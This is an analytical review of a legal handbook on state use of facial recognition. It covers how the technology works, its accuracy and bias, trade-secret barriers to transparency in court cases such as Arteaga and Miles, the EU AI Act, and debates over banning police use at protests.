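# The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State

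## What the handbook is and what technology it examines

*The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State* is a collection of nineteen chapters on how governments use facial recognition technology (FRT) and how the law responds. FRT is software that processes an image of a face, usually to identify, categorise or count people. Border agencies use it at passport gates, and police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people. Cambridge University Press published the book online on 28 March 2024 and in print a week later. The 306-page book is free to read and share.

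### The editors and their project

Rita Matulionyte and Monika Zalnieriute, who edited the book, are legal scholars in Sydney and senior fellows of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences. According to the handbook's front matter, Matulionyte works on intellectual property and technology law at Macquarie University and has co-written reports for the European Patent Office and the governments of South Korea and Australia. That background explains why a book about surveillance includes her chapter on trade secrets. Zalnieriute, of the University of New South Wales, writes on law and technology more broadly and contributed the chapter on protest.

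The book came out of FaceAI, a research project that the Research Council of Lithuania funded from 2021 to 2023. The editors ran the project with two Lithuanian colleagues, Agne Limante and Egle Kavoliunaite-Ragauskiene, and all four wrote chapters. The other authors joined through an online conference on 15 September 2022. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *Acknowledgements* (2024) list the conference hosts, including the London School of Economics, the University of Hamburg and an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. These origins partly explain why several authors work at the host institutions and why Lithuania, a small country with little public debate about FRT, has its own chapter.

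In *Introduction: Facial Recognition in the Modern State*, Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) justify the book by pointing to a gap in the legal literature. Earlier law books on artificial intelligence discussed facial recognition technology (FRT) only in passing. Those devoted to FRT covered a single issue, usually privacy, or a single jurisdiction, and none compared the rules internationally. The editors add that no country yet had a comprehensive legal framework for state use of FRT. They wrote this while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The Act's adoption in 2024 makes the remark dated but does not quite refute it, since the Act leaves much to national law.

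The editors concentrate on governments because governments, unlike companies, can back the technology with coercion. This focus is sensible but hard to maintain, because police buy their software from companies, and some of those companies also supply the face images. The American firm Clearview AI, for example, built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the web. The editors concede that private firms appear in many chapters.

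### Who wrote it, and how it is arranged

Part I has eight chapters organized by problem, from the engineering and history of FRT through trade secrets, privacy, discrimination and protest to war. Part II has eleven chapters organized by jurisdiction. Six are on Europe (two on EU law, two on the United Kingdom, and one each on Germany and Lithuania), and the rest cover the United States, Brazil, China, Australia with New Zealand, and Morocco. The editors correctly count five regions of the world, but Africa and South America are represented by one country each.

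Most of the handbook's contributors are lawyers. Some have experience inside public institutions. Liz Campbell, who co-wrote the chapter on Australia and New Zealand, sits on the British Home Office's ethics group for biometrics and forensics, and Andreas Engel, who wrote on Germany, clerked at the German Constitutional Court. Neil Selwyn, Mark Andrejevic and their co-authors come from sociology and media studies. Sylvia Bergh's team did interviews and observation in Morocco, where documents alone would have provided little information. Ali Akbari, an engineer who has built AI systems for clients including Australia's Department of Home Affairs, wrote the technical chapter.

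The book appears to have few published reviews, if any. Macquarie University's catalogue record lists it as peer-reviewed, and Cambridge's page shows five works that cite it.

### How widespread is police use?

The introduction opens by stating that 70 per cent of police forces have access to some form of FRT. Its footnote leads to a survey published in June 2021 by Comparitech, a website on privacy and security products. Biometric Update's *Comparitech facial recognition report highlights growing, variable global market* explains that researchers scored the 100 most populous countries from 0 to 5 in several categories, including police use, airports and schools.

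The survey counted countries rather than police forces, of which the United States alone has thousands. It therefore shows only that researchers found some police access to facial recognition in about 70 of 100 countries.

Matulionyte's chapter gives the figure differently, as seven in ten governments using FRT on a large scale. This is a stronger claim, and it concerns governments rather than police forces. The survey probably reported both findings, since a later, undated edition, Comparitech's *Facial recognition around the world*, includes both: 75 per cent of police forces have access to FRT, and three-quarters of governments use it on a large scale. The researchers worked from news sites and official sources, so they could have missed any use that a government had kept quiet. The later edition is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of countries with FRT in some airports as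 68 per cent in one place and about 65 per cent in another. It seems safe to conclude only that police in most large countries have at least some access.

### How the software recognises a face

Akbari's account begins with detection, in which the software finds every face in an image, cuts each one out and aligns it so that tilted and upright heads can be compared.

The next step turns the face into a list of numbers, known as a template. Early systems did this with rules that engineers wrote by hand for measuring the eyes, nose and mouth and the distances between them. People could follow how such a system reached its result, but a shadow or a turned head easily caused errors. In the early 1990s, a method called Eigenfaces instead treated the whole photograph as one long string of pixel values and used statistics to reduce it to a few patterns in which faces differ. Today's systems use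 deep neural networks, which learn what to extract. Developers train them on many pairs of photographs, each labelled 1 if both show the same person and 0 if they do not. FaceNet, one of the early networks of this kind, had 140 million adjustable parameters. Nobody wrote those values down as rules, so it is very hard to explain why the software found two faces alike.

The software then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards agency that tests most of the industry's algorithms, warns that this score is not a probability. If an officer sees a score of 0.9, it does not mean the match is 90 per cent certain. Each developer picks its own scale, and some run from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

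Finally, the system's operator chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it ought to find. For a given algorithm and set of photographs, no change to the threshold can reduce both errors, so setting it is a policy decision about which error is worse.

What the threshold has to achieve depends on the task. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches for an unknown face among many known ones. It is harder for a reason that takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a comparison of two strangers yields a false match with probability f. A search through N strangers then yields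 at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f as long as that product is small. (The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true of faces.) Let f be one in a million. Against a watchlist of 1,000 people, the set of known faces for which police are looking, about one innocent passer-by in 1,000 will set off an alert. Against a database of 12 million, the same setting would produce about twelve false matches per search, and the operator would need a far stricter threshold.

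Police use FRT to identify people in two ways. Live FRT compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist; EU law calls this real-time remote biometric identification. Retrospective FRT starts from an existing photograph or recording, such as a still from a shop's security camera. It often uses no threshold and returns the most similar faces in the database, ranked for an investigator to review. The list has a top match even when the person in the picture is not in the database, so the result depends heavily on the investigator's judgment. Live FRT flags only matches that meet a similarity threshold, and officers have much less time to check them.

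Akbari also points out that when a typical police system picks the wrong person, any of six parties may be at fault, which matters for the legal chapters. A university may have invented the algorithm, one company turned it into a product, another supplied the training photographs, and a third built the software that officers see. The police then choose the settings, and somebody takes the picture.

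### How accurate it is

Most of the handbook's accuracy figures come from *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* (Kuhlmann, 2024). Kuhlmann reports that verification algorithms have reached 99.97 per cent accuracy in NIST's tests. Identification is less accurate. The best system scored 94.4 per cent on footage of passengers walking through boarding gates, and leading algorithms scored between 36 and 87 per cent at a sports venue, depending on camera position.

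These figures were old when the book appeared. The first comes from an April 2020 article by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The boarding-gate test comes from a March 2017 NIST report, which predates much of the progress made with neural networks.

Newer results are much better. In early 2023 the French company Idemia found the right person in 99.88 per cent of searches against 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire (2024) reported in *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* that by July 2024 the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent in NIST's one-to-many test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round this August. Verification has also improved among lower-ranked algorithms. NIST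 listed more than 350 algorithms in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, and the one ranked 112th for border photographs failed to match 1.08 per cent of genuine pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

These numbers come from mugshots, visa pictures and border photographs, which show people standing still and facing a camera. The 36 to 87 per cent came from the sports venue, where people were walking and may not have known that a camera was there. Comparing the two therefore cannot establish that the problem at the venue has gone away. Algorithms have surely improved on such footage too, but a mugshot test cannot measure by how much.

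Averages also hide differences between groups of people. NIST tests this with photographs of people born in four regions. In one result, searches on East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches on East European women, and searches on West African women did so about 19 times as often. The test database holds more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, which creates more chances for error. But that explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference, and the rest presumably reflects how poorly that algorithm tells East Asian women apart. The gap varies between algorithms, so a police force would need to know which one it has bought.

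### What a small error rate does in a crowd

In a hypothetical case, a police force scans 50,000 faces with live FRT, and the system recognises all ten people who are on its watchlist. If the system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 people not on the list, and so is right about 99.9 per cent of them, it also produces about 50 false alerts. About five in every six alerts then point to the wrong person.

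| Assumed false-alert rate | False alerts in 50,000 scans | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 67% |

The table slightly overstates the software's accuracy, since a real system would probably miss some of the ten. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes the same calculation as the top row in *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*. At a 1 per cent error rate, the system would wrongly flag 100 out of 10,000 people whom police are not looking for.

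The result follows from how rare wanted people are in a crowd. False alerts grow with the number of people who walk past, while correct alerts grow only with the number of wanted people among them. Police can improve the ratio by using a shorter watchlist, by going where they have reason to expect the person, or by setting a stricter threshold, though a stricter threshold misses more wanted people. They can also have an officer compare the two faces before anyone is stopped. That saves most of the 50 from being questioned, provided the officer is willing to reject the system's match.

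### Everyday uses, old origins and a war

Three chapters in Part I put facial recognition in a wider context. Selwyn, Andrejevic and their co-authors start with uses that hardly anyone objects to, such as unlocking a phone, boarding a plane or paying for a school lunch. Casinos use facial recognition to keep out people who have asked to be barred for problem gambling, and the same cameras can identify big spenders as they arrive.

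The chapter's concern is function creep, in which a system installed for one purpose is later used for others. Moscow is the clearest case. The city introduced its cameras citing visitors' safety at the 2018 football World Cup, extended them to enforce quarantine during the pandemic, and then used them to identify people protesting against the war in Ukraine. In parts of India, police took over a check-in system for home quarantine and used it to enforce house arrest. These examples show that function creep happens but not how often, because people rarely write about systems that are still used only for their original purpose. The chapter also makes an argument that does not depend on how common function creep is. People can decline to use face recognition on a phone but not in a street they have to walk down, so rules that rely on notices and consent do little in public places.

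Simon Michael Taylor objects to the usual account that the American computer scientist Woody Bledsoe invented FRT in California in the 1960s. Bledsoe's group used a stylus and an electronic tablet to trace the facial features in about 2,000 police mugshots by hand, and the computer compared the distances between features. Taylor points out that French police invented the mugshot, in 1879 according to his chapter (the editors' introduction says the eighteenth century, apparently by mistake).

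Taylor's more surprising ancestor is Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, an Indian statistician who in 1936 published a way of measuring how far apart two sets of measurements are. Mahalanobis wanted it for classifying castes and races in British India. For two faces with measurements x and y, the distance is

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)],

where S records how much each measurement varies in the population and how the measurements vary together. A centimetre's difference counts for more in a feature that hardly varies than in one that varies a lot. Taylor holds that modern FRT still relies on this formula. That is true of some systems, but FaceNet uses ordinary straight-line distance, which is what remains of the formula when S drops out, and statisticians use the Mahalanobis distance for all sorts of things that have nothing to do with race. The lineage is real enough as history. It says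 little about whether a system bought today will discriminate. Taylor is on firmer ground about supply chains, where cameras, training photographs and code come from many countries and sometimes from unlikely places, such as software for recognising farm animals, and where a police force may have no idea what it has bought.

Limante's chapter, finished in September 2022, describes the first big war in which an army has used FRT openly. Clearview AI offered its software to Ukraine soon after the Russian invasion, and the defence ministry was reportedly using it by mid-March. In the first fifty days, Ukrainian officials ran more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. They then contacted the families of the dead to let them recover the bodies and to get past Russian censorship about losses. Ukraine has also used FRT to look for suspected war criminals and, according to public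 reports, for infiltrators at checkpoints. Limante finds that Russia has used FRT mainly at home, to track down anti-war protesters through city cameras.

Much of this evidence comes from officials and press reports, and Limante says outsiders cannot tell how well the checkpoint searches worked. There is little research on how accurately the software recognises the dead, whose faces may be injured or decomposed. A wrong match gives a family false news of a death. At a checkpoint, it could lead to someone being prosecuted or killed. Limante argues that no one should decide a person's fate on a match alone, but doubts that soldiers in the middle of a war will always stop to check. Limante also does not expect the cameras to be removed when the fighting ends. In September 2022 the Kyiv region was already planning to put more of them in public places to search for saboteurs.

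## Matulionyte on trade secrets and transparency in policing

Companies that sell facial recognition to police keep much of what they know about it secret. In *Transparency of Facial Recognition Technology and Trade Secrets*, Matulionyte (2024) examines how far trade secrets stop people from learning what they need to know about these systems. She argues that they do so less often than critics suppose, but that when they do, trade secret law offers almost no remedy.

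She defines transparency and explainability more narrowly than most writers. Transparency means providing information about a system's model, algorithm and data. This can range from admitting that police use the system to handing over the photographs used to train it. Explainability means giving a technical account of how the system functions and why it produced a particular output, such as a match between two faces. Developers usually generate these accounts with special software.

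Besides the legal literature, Matulionyte draws on 32 online interviews from October 2021 to March 2022. The interviewees were police officers, government officials, NGO staff, IT experts and legal experts in Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region.

### Six groups and one system

Suppose a police force licenses a live facial recognition system from a company and puts the cameras outside a railway station. Matulionyte identifies six groups with a legitimate interest in knowing about it, and they want quite different things.

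| Who asks | What they want to know | Need for information |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | Where, when and why police use the system, how accurate it is, how to complain | Low |
| Officers at the station | How it works in general, its limits, its accuracy in different settings | Low |
| The force's buyers | Accuracy, certification and trial results; if they have experts, details of the training data | Medium |
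| NGOs and researchers | How often police use it and with what results; if they have experts, its parameters and training data | Medium |
| Auditors and certifiers | Parameters, training data, design decisions, test procedures | High |
| Court experts | Much the same as auditors | High |

Someone the police stop by mistake will also want to know what went wrong. One IT expert compared this to a traveller who loses a visa because the software confused two people. The traveller would want to know that someone with a similar face and the same name had a criminal record, but would have no use for the algorithm. Officers would benefit from seeing which watchlist picture triggered the alert and how close the match was.

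The medium rating for NGOs averages two very different kinds of request. Some groups only want to know whether the cameras have led to any arrests, while others want full disclosure. INCLO (2025), an international network of civil liberties organisations, published principles for police use of FRT that cite the handbook. The network's demands include the source code and the training data, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties network calls for radical transparency in police use*.

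Matulionyte thinks hardly any of the six groups needs explainability. Most passers-by and officers lack the technical knowledge to understand such explanations. Auditors and expert NGOs might use them to look for errors or bias, as developers do, but the techniques are unreliable. One NGO interviewee thought that police users need no explanation because an officer can compare the two faces. This is a little too optimistic, because an officer can spot an obvious mismatch, but the software's worst mistakes may well involve people who look alike.

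Matulionyte then sets explainability aside, since explanations disclose little confidential information and stop being secret once a user sees them. In contrast, her earlier article, *Reconciling trade secrets and explainable AI* (2022), started from the concern that trade secrets could interfere with explainability, and used face recognition as a case study to examine when the two conflict and what to do about it. The handbook's narrower definition may account for much of the difference.

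She also warns that transparency can do harm, because people who learn that police use FRT at public gatherings may stay away from protests. This is a real problem, but it does not justify secrecy by companies. People are deterred by knowing that the cameras are there, and letting a university examine the source code would not deter them further.

### What a company can keep secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not have it and that its owner takes care to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it does not have to be registered or published. The protection is limited, since a competitor may take a product apart to work out how it functions.

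For the station system, the company could claim secrecy for the algorithm's design, parameters and weights, and for the source code. It could also claim the data and methods it used to train and check the software, and the settings, methods and results of real-life tests. Matulionyte says only that the law could protect all this. She notes that confidentiality alone does not make something a trade secret in law, but she does not work out which items would not qualify.

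She then compares this list with what the six groups want, and finds three outcomes.

For passers-by and officers, transparency does not conflict with trade secrets. The purpose of the cameras and the way to complain about them have no independent commercial value, so the company has nothing to protect. Accuracy is less clear, because Matulionyte treats accuracy rates as general information that anyone may have, but also lists the results of real-life tests among the things a company may keep secret. NIST's laboratory scores don't show how often this system is wrong at this station. A passer-by who wants to know that needs the result of a real-life test, which the company might refuse to disclose.

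Auditors and court experts ask for real trade secrets, but Matulionyte calls the conflict with transparency nominal because existing rules already deal with it. Auditors normally work under a duty of confidentiality, and judges can keep evidence from the public. In New South Wales, for example, a court can suppress information when publishing it would prejudice the administration of justice.

The actual conflicts between trade secrets and transparency affect the police force's buyers, NGOs and researchers. Buyers can demand information in the contract, but they may lack good legal advice or bargaining power, or may not foresee what they will need to know five years later. A government interviewee described agencies that had bought AI tools and then struggled to get confidential information about them. NGOs can request information under freedom of information laws, but these laws generally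 exempt trade secrets.

It seems odd to treat police forces and NGOs alike. A police force can refuse to buy if it cannot get answers, but an NGO has nothing to bargain with, and the people it speaks for cannot choose another supplier.

### The public interest defence

In common-law countries, a person sued by a company for revealing confidential information can argue that the disclosure served the public interest. Suppose an engineer at the company leaks test results showing that the station system often misidentifies people from ethnic minorities. Matulionyte doubts that this defence would protect the engineer.

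Courts disagree about how broadly it applies. Some judges have based it on press freedom and the public's right to know the truth. Others confine it to exposing serious wrongdoing, and Australian courts have read it narrowly, to cover matters such as national security, breaches of the law and fraud. One English judgment refers to "misdeeds of a serious nature and importance to the country". A biased algorithm, or a company's failure to disclose it, may not qualify.

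Courts are also more willing to excuse the engineer for telling a proper authority than for telling an NGO or the public. In this example the proper authority might be the police, who are also the company's customer. The engineer could perhaps safely warn the force that chose the system, but not the researchers who want to test it independently. And the engineer may not be able to show that the system breaks any rule until someone outside the company has examined it, which they can't do until the engineer has made the disclosure.

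Matulionyte's most important objection is that the defence protects people who already hold the information but gives nobody a right to obtain it, so the NGO would still depend on a leak.

This is convincing, but the defence is rather an easy target, because nobody designed it to get information out of companies. Matulionyte gives only a few sentences each to procurement rules and freedom of information laws, which do have that purpose. She ends by calling for research on how to balance the interests of developers against those of police buyers and public interest groups.

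One possible reform would remove trade secret protection in areas of great public interest. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, accept that the public has good reasons to know more about AI systems, but they oppose such exemptions for AI because they expect the exemptions to create uncertainty, cover too much and work badly.

### Who spoke for the people on camera

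Matulionyte interviewed no one as a member of the public whom police had scanned or stopped, and experts spoke on their behalf. For instance, an IT expert invented the example of the traveller without a visa. Her footnotes cite only about seven of the 32 interviewees, and the same IT expert is her source on what auditors need and on developers' habit of keeping technical information secret. The interviews illustrate the classification well enough, but they are too limited to show that people who face a false match would be content with a general explanation.

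*Typology of transparency as best practice* (Bernot, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they would not be. The study interviewed 30 Australian experts from technology, policy and universities. One, a developer with about twenty years' experience, had helped design a border system that kept stopping him while letting his family through. He could guess why, but could not say whether it amounted to discrimination, and said that the people affected usually "don't have the full picture". To prove discrimination, a person needs error rates for different groups, which a traveller cannot work out from his own experience.

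The study came out in July 2026, but its interviews ran from April 2022 to March 2023, starting just after Matulionyte's ended. It therefore mainly adds a second group of interviewees rather than a later view. All of them were experts, a limitation it shares with Matulionyte's study. Police and companies were hard to recruit, and some firms took months to reply and then stopped responding.

### When a defendant asks

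Matulionyte's claim that courts can manage the conflict is easier to test, because defendants have challenged secret algorithms in court. She cites *State v. Loomis*, which concerned a different technology. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer would not disclose the algorithm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) had to decide whether using the score violated due process, partly because the program's proprietary nature kept defendants from challenging its accuracy. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the court ruled 7–0 that judges may use the scores if they observe certain cautions.

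Matulionyte mentions *Loomis* as the usual example of trade secrets blocking transparency and says the truth is more nuanced, but she never reconciles the case with her nominal category. A rule that keeps evidence confidential helps a defendant only if a judge first orders the company to produce the evidence, which did not happen in *Loomis*.

A New Jersey case about facial recognition went better for the defendant, at least formally. After an armed robbery in 2019, detectives sent security footage to the New York police, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees of the shop then picked out his photograph. His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the full list of candidates, any edits to the picture and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, and the trial judge refused to order the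 rest.

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision. Prosecutors had argued only that Arteaga should subpoena the material himself, not that trade secrets prevented them from obtaining it. The judges also relied on a 2021 ruling about DNA software, in which the court had let the defence see proprietary code under a protective order, the same arrangement Matulionyte has in mind.

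Yet Arteaga never got the information. Prosecutors said they could not provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his family. Public defenders told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases also said they had no information about the software.

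In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court later narrowed that ruling. The trial judge in this murder case had ordered prosecutors to produce the same thirteen items. The justices unanimously held that defendants are not automatically entitled to the list. Prosecutors must disclose which software they used, who made it, how well it performs, who ran the search, and which photographs were submitted and returned. The court said this is the minimum a fair trial requires in most cases. Miles's case shows why these facts matter, since one search had ranked him only eighth of ten candidates.

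A different test applies to source code. Whoever wants to withhold it must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", and the judge considers, among other things, whether an expert supports the request and whether a protective order would keep the code safe. Miles's lawyer admitted not knowing whether the code would help, so the court reversed the part of the order covering source code but left Miles free to ask again.

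A defendant who must show a need for source code before seeing it is in a similar position to the engineer who cannot prove wrongdoing before the test. The problem is less severe in court because the defendant gets the basic information first, which may show whether the code is worth requesting. Arteaga's expert made a detailed case for disclosure without having seen the code. In New Jersey, then, Matulionyte's category of nominal conflict fits the basic information fairly well. For source code, the conflict remains actual until the defendant can show a need.

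### Gaps that trade secret law cannot fill

Even a court order is useless if nobody has the records. In *Miles*, the state police could find no record of a request for the search, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from.

In *Increasing transparency around facial recognition technologies in law enforcement*, Matulionyte (2023) proposes criteria for how much transparency different uses of FRT require, from low-risk to high-risk. She also examines organisational, technical, legal and operational barriers to transparency, treating trade secrets as one of many. In some ways this is a better starting point than the handbook chapter, which could leave a reader thinking that companies are the main problem.

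Evidence from Australia supports the same conclusion. Bernot and colleagues distinguish five kinds of transparency: technical (design and training data), functional (accuracy and errors), procedural (legal basis and responsibility), public (whether people know about the system) and contextual (whether it suits the place). Trade secrets mostly affect technical and functional transparency, and they are not the only obstacle to either. Australia has no official figures on how accurately FRT recognises Indigenous people, so changing trade secret law could not make them public. A federal employee explained that the country does not always retain the data needed for such testing.

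### What European law adds

Matulionyte examines only the common-law defence, which is surprising in a book with six chapters on Europe. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, and has a separate exception for freedom of expression and information. Neither exception requires a misdeed of national importance, so the engineer at the station company would probably be safer in Europe. The directive also leaves in place laws that oblige companies to disclose information, and Mylly (2023), in *Transparent AI*, points out that access rules in other EU legislation also matter. But the exceptions protect only people who already have the information, so Matulionyte's main objection still applies.

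The AI Act, still a draft when Matulionyte wrote, does more to resolve one of the two actual conflicts she identifies, over what companies disclose to the police, than the other. Where the Act permits remote biometric identification, it treats it as high-risk, so the company must give the police instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, details of the training data. The police therefore no longer depend entirely on what they can negotiate.

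NGOs gain much less. The Act requires high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, but police biometric systems go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. A researcher therefore cannot look up the station cameras there. The person whom police stopped may gain slightly more, since the Act gives people a right, with exceptions, to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

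Regulators can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code too if other ways of checking the system prove insufficient, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. Margoni and King (2026) stress that this duty is subject to the directive's rules on lawful disclosure and the public interest, so trade secrecy does not automatically prevent disclosure. A less hopeful post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that the Act has no procedure for settling disputes over trade secrets, and that authorities may have to go to court before they see anything.

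The EU's Court of Justice set out part of such a procedure in February 2025, in a case about credit scoring. A company that cites trade secrets to refuse a person's request for information must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. But the ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, and a separate directive covers most police work.

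The Act's confidentiality rules have applied since August 2025. Its original text set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main ones, for uses such as police biometrics, to December 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, a force whose station cameras were running before that August 2026 date could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the company significantly changed the design in the meantime.

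## Whether police facial recognition should be banned or permitted by statute

Transparency rules presuppose that police may use FRT. Several contributors to the handbook consider whether the law should allow it. Monika Zalnieriute wants police use in public places banned, or at least suspended. Paul De Hert and Georgios Bouchagiar want legislators to prohibit particular practices in precise terms. Nessa Lynch and Liz Campbell would allow only uses that a statute expressly authorises. Simone Kuhlmann thinks that EU fundamental rights law permits FRT within tight limits.

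### Protest and anonymity

Zalnieriute (2024) argues in *Power and Protest* that protesters need to gather somewhere visible, usually a street or a square, and to feel safe enough to come. A crowd makes them feel safe because nobody in it stands out. Live FRT removes that anonymity because it can identify people as they march past. Wearing a mask offers little protection, since a masked protester risks arrest, and an arrest puts biometric data on file anyway.

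Zalnieriute also argues that existing law will not help much. American courts have mostly declined to apply the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, to what people expose in public or to surveillance that comes before an investigation. Discrimination law deals with unequal treatment, so it offers little protection when police scan everyone in a crowd. Human rights law binds governments but largely leaves out their suppliers. Her example is IBM, which supplied video surveillance technology to police in the Philippines in 2012, although human rights organisations knew the Davao force for its brutality. She therefore wants binding human rights duties for suppliers as well as limits on police.

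It is less clear how far she would go. In their introduction, Matulionyte and Zalnieriute describe the chapter as an argument for prohibition. In the chapter itself, she writes that legislatures should "regulate or entirely ban" police use, and she ends by proposing a ban, "or at least suspension", in public spaces until someone independent has examined whether the technology discriminates. That condition fits her argument badly, because a system that recognised everybody equally well would pass the examination and still take away people's anonymity in a crowd.

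She relies mainly on cases for evidence. Police in India kept a database that included "habitual protesters" and used it at a prime ministerial rally in December 2019. In Hong Kong that year, demonstrators broke lampposts that they believed contained FRT software. Rasheed Shabazz, an activist in Oakland, believes that a program combining FRT with social media led to his arrest near a Black Lives Matter protest in 2014. The cases vary in strength, but together they establish that governments use FRT against protesters and that protesters object to it, though not how many people it has kept from protesting.

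### Whether cameras keep people away

Staying at home is an example of what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they fear being watched. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do. One of the better-known attempts looked at reading rather than marching. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance.

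In a survey on FRT that the London Policing Ethics Panel published in 2019, more than a third of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it live. But people do not always do what they say they will in surveys, and "events" could include concerts as well as protests. The effect is plausible, but nobody can say with confidence how large it is. A proper test would compare attendance at similar marches with and without cameras.

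London has since provided something like that pair. The Metropolitan Police did not use live FRT at the Unite the Kingdom rally of September 2025, organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. They had used it at Notting Hill Carnival only weeks before and had to deny accusations of double standards, according to Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*. When the march returned on 16 May 2026, the police used it, as Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) confirms. Comparing turnout would still prove little, because the cameras were not the only thing that could have put people off. The force announced them only three days ahead, and it also planned for drones, helicopters and about 4,000 officers, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time*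 (2026).

The force planned to put the cameras in an area of Camden that people going to the march were likely to use, and cited intelligence as its justification. Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR* reports that Britain's Biometrics Commissioner warned that misidentifications and infringements of rights could lead to lawsuits. Zalnieriute's argument applies equally to these marchers, who were anti-immigration, although most of her examples involve anti-racist or pro-democracy protesters.

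Reports called this the first use of live FRT at a protest. It was the first in London if the force's commissioner was right to say in 2025 that live FRT had never been used at a protest there. *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest* (Gabrielli, 2025) cites a January 2024 headline about London police deploying facial recognition "during" protests over Israel and Palestine, but the headline may refer to cameras elsewhere in the city. The use was not the first in Britain, because South Wales Police had used live FRT at a demonstration outside a Cardiff arms fair in 2018, one of the deployments at issue in the *Bridges* case.

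Police defend the cameras on the grounds that they find wanted people, and they do. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000 faces, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). Whether those arrests justify the scanning depends on what the arrested people had done and how much being scanned harms everyone else. Research on chilling effects has not yet established the extent of that harm.

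### Precise prohibitions

De Hert and Bouchagiar (2024), in *European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement*, begin with the principle of legality. Unless legislators tell officials plainly what they may not do, citizens lack protection and even regulators are unsure what the law forbids. European data protection law is abstract by design, and its two main instruments mention neither cameras nor drones. De Hert and Bouchagiar therefore examine about fifteen federal, state and local initiatives on biometrics or facial recognition in the United States.

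The chapter draws three lessons for Europe from American legislation. American texts name the practice they forbid, such as profiting from someone's biometric data. Many contain outright bans, or moratoria that only a detailed new law can lift. They also use remedies from several branches of law, including consumer, competition and criminal law. A Baltimore ordinance, for instance, made private use of facial recognition a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. Washington State forbids police to rely on a match alone to establish probable cause, a rule with no equivalent in the EU's directive on police data.

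Ten of the fifteen measures became law, if Portland's two ordinances are counted separately. The other eight are the Illinois and Texas biometric privacy statutes, California's Privacy Rights Act and its ban on biometric surveillance through police body cameras, New York's moratorium in schools, Virginia's consumer data law (which De Hert and Bouchagiar call "proposed"), Washington's statute and the Baltimore ordinance. Congress never passed the three federal bills, and the Indiana and New Jersey bills seem to have failed too. Baltimore's ordinance expired on December 31, 2022, and California's body-camera ban lapsed the next day.

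Each lesson relies on a bill that failed. The authors cite the National Biometric Information Privacy Act for strict consent, the Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act for remedies, and the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act for bans, calling the last "probably" the best example. They describe the moratorium bill as forbidding federal agencies to use the technology, as if it were in force. A failed bill can be a good model for drafting, but it is not evidence that legislators will accept such a rule or that the rule works. Most of the ten bills that passed regulate businesses or schools rather than police.

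Another proposal is joint enforcement. The test case is Clearview AI, which sells police access to faces it has collected from the web. The British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation in July 2020. Britain fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data, and Australia ordered it to destroy the images it had taken. Italy fined it €20 million, and France told it to stop. Lynch and Campbell write in *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) that four Australian police forces had been offered free trials, and that police at first denied using the product.

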